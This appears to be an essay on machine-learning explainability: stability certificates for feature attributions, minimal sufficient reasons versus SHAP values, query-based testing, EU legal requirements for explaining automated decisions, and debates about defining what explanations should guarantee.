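Xue, Alur and Wong (2023) argue in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* that an explanation should still hold when more information is added. In their example, a vision transformer labelled a photograph "goldfish", and SHAP ranked the image patches by importance. With only the top quarter of the patches visible and the rest set to zero, the network still predicted "goldfish", but revealing one more patch changed the prediction to "axolotl".

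Under one definition, a selection of patches is stable if revealing more of the image never changes the predicted class. This differs from the stability of saliency maps, which means that the map should stay the same when the image changes slightly.

Checking this directly is impractical. If an image has 64 patches and the explanation selects 16, there are $2^{48}$ (about 280 trillion) ways to reveal some of the other 48. Xue and colleagues therefore certify a weaker property, that revealing up to $r$ more patches cannot change the class. They call $r$ the radius.

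To make a proof possible, they alter the model. The smoothed model runs the original network on many copies of the image, in which each patch is visible with probability $\lambda$, and averages the class probabilities. Since any given patch is visible in only a fraction $\lambda$ of the copies, revealing it can change each average by at most $\lambda$. The lead of the top class over the runner-up can therefore shrink by at most $2\lambda$ per patch. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the two highest averages when only the selected patches are available, the class cannot change within the radius

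$$r = \frac{p_A - p_B}{2\lambda}.$$

For example, if the averages are 0.8 and 0.1 and $\lambda = 1/8$, then $r = 2.8$, so no two extra patches can change the class. The lead cannot exceed 1, so the radius cannot exceed $1/(2\lambda)$. This limit is four patches out of 64 for $\lambda = 1/8$ and one patch for $\lambda = 1/2$.

If each patch were hidden independently, an exact average would require $2^{64}$ masked copies. The proof works without independence, so Xue and colleagues use 64 masks arranged so that each patch is visible in exactly the right share of them. Each prediction then takes 64 runs of the network instead of one.

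Smoothing also reduces accuracy, because the network receives less of each image. Accuracy fell most for ResNet50, a convolutional network, and less for transformers. The 2023 paper describes the reduction as small, but a later paper by Xue, Wong and others describes the trade-offs as severe.

The certificate applies only to the smoothed model, so it is no guarantee for a hospital that uses the original. When Xue and colleagues tried to change the smoothed model's prediction by adding to the selections, the prediction often stayed the same even with additions covering up to half of the image. This suggests, but does not prove, that the true tolerance is often much greater than the certified one.

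### Estimating how often the prediction changes

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, replace "never" with "rarely". Their stability rate is the share of all possible additions of up to $r$ features that leave the predicted class unchanged. They estimate it by drawing $N$ additions at random and running the model on each. The estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true rate with probability at least $1 - \delta$ if

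$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$, the values they used, this takes 150 runs. Getting within 0.01 with 99% confidence would take about 26,500. The method works on any classifier without altering it, and it can distinguish explanations that look alike. In an example on the research group's blog, DebugML, LIME and SHAP highlighted similar patches of one photograph, but their stability rates at a radius of 2 were 0.37 and 0.76, respectively.

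An explanation can have a high stability rate and still have a serious weakness. Jin and colleagues divided images into 196 patches and selected 49, which left 147 hidden. Suppose that adding one particular hidden patch changes the predicted class, but adding any other single patch does not. At a radius of 1 there are 148 possible additions, including adding nothing, and 147 of them are harmless. The stability rate is therefore 99.3%, even though the explanation fails the stricter test at the smallest possible radius. A sample of 150 additions would miss the harmful patch 36% of the time.

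Jin and colleagues also describe a sampling test for "hard" stability, which allows no exceptions. If every sampled addition leaves the class unchanged, the test puts an upper bound on the share of additions that would change it, but cannot show that there are none. They acknowledge that statistical certificates may not be enough in some high-stakes settings.

The results for large radii are also weaker than they sound. Every set of up to $r$ of the 147 hidden patches is equally likely to be sampled, and far more sets contain about half of the patches than contain 100. At a radius of 100, a typical draw therefore adds only about 74 patches. Jin and colleagues mention an alternative definition that fixes the number of added features, which would avoid this problem.

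Neither kind of certificate can detect a shortcut. If a copyright tag is enough to make a classifier output "horse" and nothing else in the picture can change that output, a selection containing only the tag is perfectly stable. The certificates also depend on how the software hides a patch. Setting it to zero leaves a blank square, which may itself affect the network's output.

### Features that force the output

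A formal sufficient reason is a stricter kind of explanation, because it must hold whatever values the remaining features take. For a model $f$ and an input $x$, a set of features $S$ is sufficient if

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every possible input } x' \text{ with } x'_S = x_S.$$

A sufficient set of features is minimal if removing any one feature makes it insufficient. It is equivalent to an anchor with no exceptions anywhere in the input space.

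Suppose that a lender approves a loan if the applicant's income is high, or if the applicant has both a guarantor and a job. For an applicant with all three, there are two minimal reasons:

- {income}, because a high income secures approval whatever the other answers are.
- {guarantor, job}, because together they secure approval even if the income is low.

Neither the guarantor nor the job is sufficient alone. The set {income, job} is sufficient but not minimal, because the job is unnecessary.

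A program can find a minimal reason by starting with all the features fixed and trying to free them one at a time. It leaves a feature free if the output is still certain, and fixes it again if not. Trying to free income first leads to {guarantor, job}, while trying the guarantor first leads to {income}. Both answers are correct, but an applicant who receives only one may not realise that the other exists. A model with many features can have an enormous number of minimal reasons.

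For the same decision, marginal SHAP assigns 5/24 to income and 2/24 each to the guarantor and the job if all eight combinations of answers are equally likely. Income has the largest value, but the values do not show that income is sufficient on its own or that the guarantor helps only someone with a job.

Shapley values can also contradict sufficient reasons. For example, a lender might charge a fee of 1 to anyone with a high income. Other applicants pay nothing if they have a guarantor and 4 if they do not.

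| Income | Guarantor | Fee |
|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | 1 |
| High | No | 1 |
| Low | Yes | 0 |
| Low | No | 4 |

For an applicant with a high income and a guarantor, the only minimal reason for the fee of 1 is {income}. The guarantor is irrelevant in the sense that no minimal reason includes it. But if the four rows are equally likely, the average fee is 1.5, and the SHAP values are

$$\phi_{\text{income}} = \tfrac12\bigl[(1 - 1.5) + (1 - 0.5)\bigr] = 0, \qquad \phi_{\text{guarantor}} = \tfrac12\bigl[(0.5 - 1.5) + (1 - 1)\bigr] = -\tfrac12.$$

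SHAP gives all the credit to the irrelevant feature and none to the one that determines the fee. It has correctly divided the difference between this fee and the average, but an applicant who used the values to work out what determined the fee would be wrong. The problem also extends beyond numerical outputs. Caraker and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Huang and Marques-Silva that SHAP can misrank features even when every feature is either true or false.

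Finding sufficient reasons is easy for a decision tree but hard for a neural network, because each step requires a proof about every possible value of the free features. A ReLU unit can be active or inactive, so 20 units have about a million possible patterns and 300 units have more than $10^{90}$. Verification programs can rule out many patterns at once, but the work can still grow very quickly. Exact reasons that cover the whole input range are practical only for networks far smaller than current image classifiers or language models. Researchers can handle larger networks by letting the free features vary only slightly, but the resulting reason holds only near the original input.

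For photographs, a proof might not be useful even when it is feasible to compute. If the free pixels can take any values, they can form a picture of something else, so the minimal reason may have to include most of the image.

Excluding impossible inputs can make reasons shorter, but it assumes that those inputs will never occur. Suppose that every applicant at one bank who has a guarantor also has a job. At that bank, {guarantor} is sufficient for approval, but the same reason fails at a bank where some applicants have a guarantor and no job. A proof over all inputs would not have this problem, because it does not depend on which combinations have occurred so far.

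Even a proof that a reason holds over all inputs shows only what the model will decide, not whether the decision is correct. If high earners at the new bank often fail to repay, {income} will still be a valid reason for approval, but many of those approvals will be mistakes.

### Changing the input and running the model again

A more direct way to test a claim about a model is to query the model repeatedly, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. For example, a hospital could replace patients' ID numbers and measure how often the model's decision changes.

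Suppose that the hospital makes 300 random replacements and the decision never changes. If the true rate of changed decisions were $p$, the probability of this result would be $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting that to 0.05 gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.00994.$$

The hospital can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. If 3 of the 300 replacements had changed the decision, the upper limit would be about 2.6%. Jin and colleagues use the same calculation in their sampling test of hard stability. The number of queries does not depend on the size of the model or the number of features, so the test works for a network with billions of weights as well as for a short formula.

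The limit applies only to the distribution from which the hospital drew the replacements. Suppose its ID numbers run from 1 to 50,000 and the model treats any number above 60,000 as a sign of illness. Replacements between 1 and 50,000 will never change a decision. At another hospital whose numbers start at 100,000, the ID could affect the decision for every patient. A test would reveal this only if someone thought to include numbers from the new hospital.

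Changing one feature at a time can also miss features that matter jointly. The loan applicant with a high income, a guarantor and a job illustrates the problem:

| Change to the application | Decision |
|---|---|
| Income becomes low | Approved |
| Guarantor withdraws | Approved |
| Job ends | Approved |
| Income becomes low and guarantor withdraws | Rejected |
| Income becomes low and job ends | Rejected |

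Three hundred changes to this applicant's income alone would never affect the decision, although the rule depends on income more than on any other feature. To find out whether the lender's model uses income, a tester must also vary the other features or test a range of applicants.

Testing more features raises the chance that at least one conclusion is wrong. If a hospital runs 300 queries on each of 20 features, each conclusion has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, and the chance of at least one error could be as high as 64% if the tests are independent. To be 95% confident in all 20 limits of 1%, the hospital would need 597 queries per feature, or about 12,000 in total. This takes little compute for most classifiers, but is harder to do with a system that charges for every query or restricts access.

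Nobody can test every combination of features. With 10,000 features there are about 50 million pairs, and a shortcut may involve any of them. Attributions therefore remain useful for choosing what to test.

### What European law requires

People affected by a decision often want to know what would have changed it, and European law gives this question some weight. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union decided case C-203/22, in which a mobile phone company had refused a contract to a customer in Austria based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

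The Court held that this means explaining the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The Court suggested that telling the person how far different personal data would have led to a different result could be adequate. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must submit it to the supervisory authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see.

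Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions that rely on certain high-risk AI systems, such as those used for credit scoring or recruitment, and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 was to apply from 2 August 2026. Because the right covers only high-risk systems, its practical effect also depends on when the rules for classifying them apply.

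Neither law prescribes SHAP or any other explanation method. A loan example shows how far an attribution would meet the Court's standard. An applicant with a low income, no guarantor and no job is rejected. A high income alone would secure approval, as would a guarantor and a job together, but a guarantor alone would change nothing. The SHAP values for the rejection are −11/24 for income and −2/24 each for the missing guarantor and job. From these values the applicant could reasonably but wrongly infer that finding a guarantor would help a little.

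A short list of changes that would have led to approval is closer to what the Court described, and the lender can check it by running the model. But a lender could truthfully name only the change that is hardest to make, or one that would stop working after the next update. The list also would not explain why the lender considers income relevant, which may be what the applicant wants to dispute.

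The legal standard is also less exact than the mathematical ones. "Main elements of the decision" could mean the features with the largest attributions, a minimal sufficient reason or the smallest change that reverses the outcome. For the applicant with the fee of 1, the guarantor has the largest SHAP value, but the minimal sufficient reason is income. A court would have to decide which of these meets the requirement.

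Caraker and colleagues argue that Article 13 of the AI Act also applies when SHAP rankings change after retraining, and they propose standard wording for disclosing unstable rankings. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to disclose known or foreseeable circumstances that may lead to risks. Applying it to unstable rankings is Caraker and colleagues' own reading of the law and is not an established interpretation.

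A developer with an interest in the outcome can also make explanations misleading, so a regulator has good reason to query the model as well as read the explanations supplied with it.

### Definitions before new methods

Many disputes about explanations persist because nobody has stated what an explanation is supposed to guarantee. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argue that researchers should have settled on objectives and ways to test them before inventing methods. They ask the field to put more effort into defining what an explanation is for, specifying the properties it must have, testing those properties, and showing how people can act on the result.

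A survey of 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024 found that about 77% proposed a new method, 11% formally defined an objective for explanations and 11% included a study with users. The most commonly evaluated property was faithfulness, which 56% of papers claimed to evaluate.

These percentages are approximate because a language model read the papers and answered yes-or-no questions about them. The researchers checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 88%. An error rate of about 12% matters little for the finding that most papers propose methods, but it could substantially raise or lower a figure as small as 11%.

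Moshkovitz and colleagues also questioned 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Twenty-four had used feature attribution, and they named 16 different techniques. Eighteen said they had chosen a method partly because it was easy to implement or well documented, while 10 mentioned rigorous research. Eight had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it, and 15 said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Only three mentioned compliance with regulations as a goal.

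Even so, 15 respondents said that the explanations had helped significantly, and another 11 found them moderately helpful. Moshkovitz and colleagues treat these benefits as real but unreliable, because people obtained them informally. A less favourable interpretation is that people who cannot check an explanation may also be unable to tell whether it helped. The sample cannot show which interpretation is right, because it was small and included only people who had chosen to use such methods.

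One objection to the paper's position is that useful methods often come before theory. Engineers built successful neural networks long before anyone could explain why they worked. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that neural networks had a clear measure of progress, which was whether a new design made fewer errors on a benchmark. Explanation methods have no such measure, so researchers cannot tell which of them are improvements.

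This is a strong reply, but agreeing on a definition solves only part of the problem. SHAP values have an exact definition, yet a borrower can still be unable to answer their question with them. A definition is useful for a task only if someone shows that satisfying it helps with that task.

Chaszczewicz argues that explanation methods should be judged task by task. She describes a recurring pattern in research on images, text and graphs, in which researchers introduce a method with simple demonstrations, others find tests that it fails, and further work produces conflicting results about when the method can be trusted.

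Many researchers have used attention weights to show which words mattered to a language model. In one example, a model was given two sentences saying that John and Sandra had each travelled to the garden, followed by the question "Where is Sandra?" It gave the most weight to the word "garden" in the sentence about Sandra. Jain and Wallace found that they could move this weight to the sentence about John with almost no change in the output, and concluded that attention is not an explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that altering the weights separately for each example was too easy. When they trained a whole model to produce misleading weights, they could not get the weights as far from the original ones. Vashishth and colleagues then argued that these studies had all examined one type of language task and that attention was more informative in others.

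If they are right, it would be a mistake to make a general judgment about attention. Testing on artificial data with a known correct explanation does not remove the difficulty, because a method that recovers a planted pattern may still fail on the real data a user cares about. Chaszczewicz concludes that current methods are not reliable enough to use without considering the task.

This view is in some tension with the hopes of Srinivas, a lead author of the position paper. In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, Srinivas (2026) would like explainability to have a shared challenge comparable to ImageNet, on which progress would count as progress for the whole field. ImageNet could play that role because people agree on which object a picture shows. But "Why did the model reject this loan?" has several correct answers, even for a rule with three features.

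A set of separate challenges would fit the evidence better. One could be to predict which changes to a record would reverse a decision, with the answers checked by running the model. Another could be to identify which of two equally accurate models relies on a planted shortcut, and a third to predict which model will do better at a new hospital. Each has a correct answer that does not depend on an explanation method, so an attribution could be compared with simpler tools such as the model's own confidence. A method that did well on one challenge would still need to be tested on the others.
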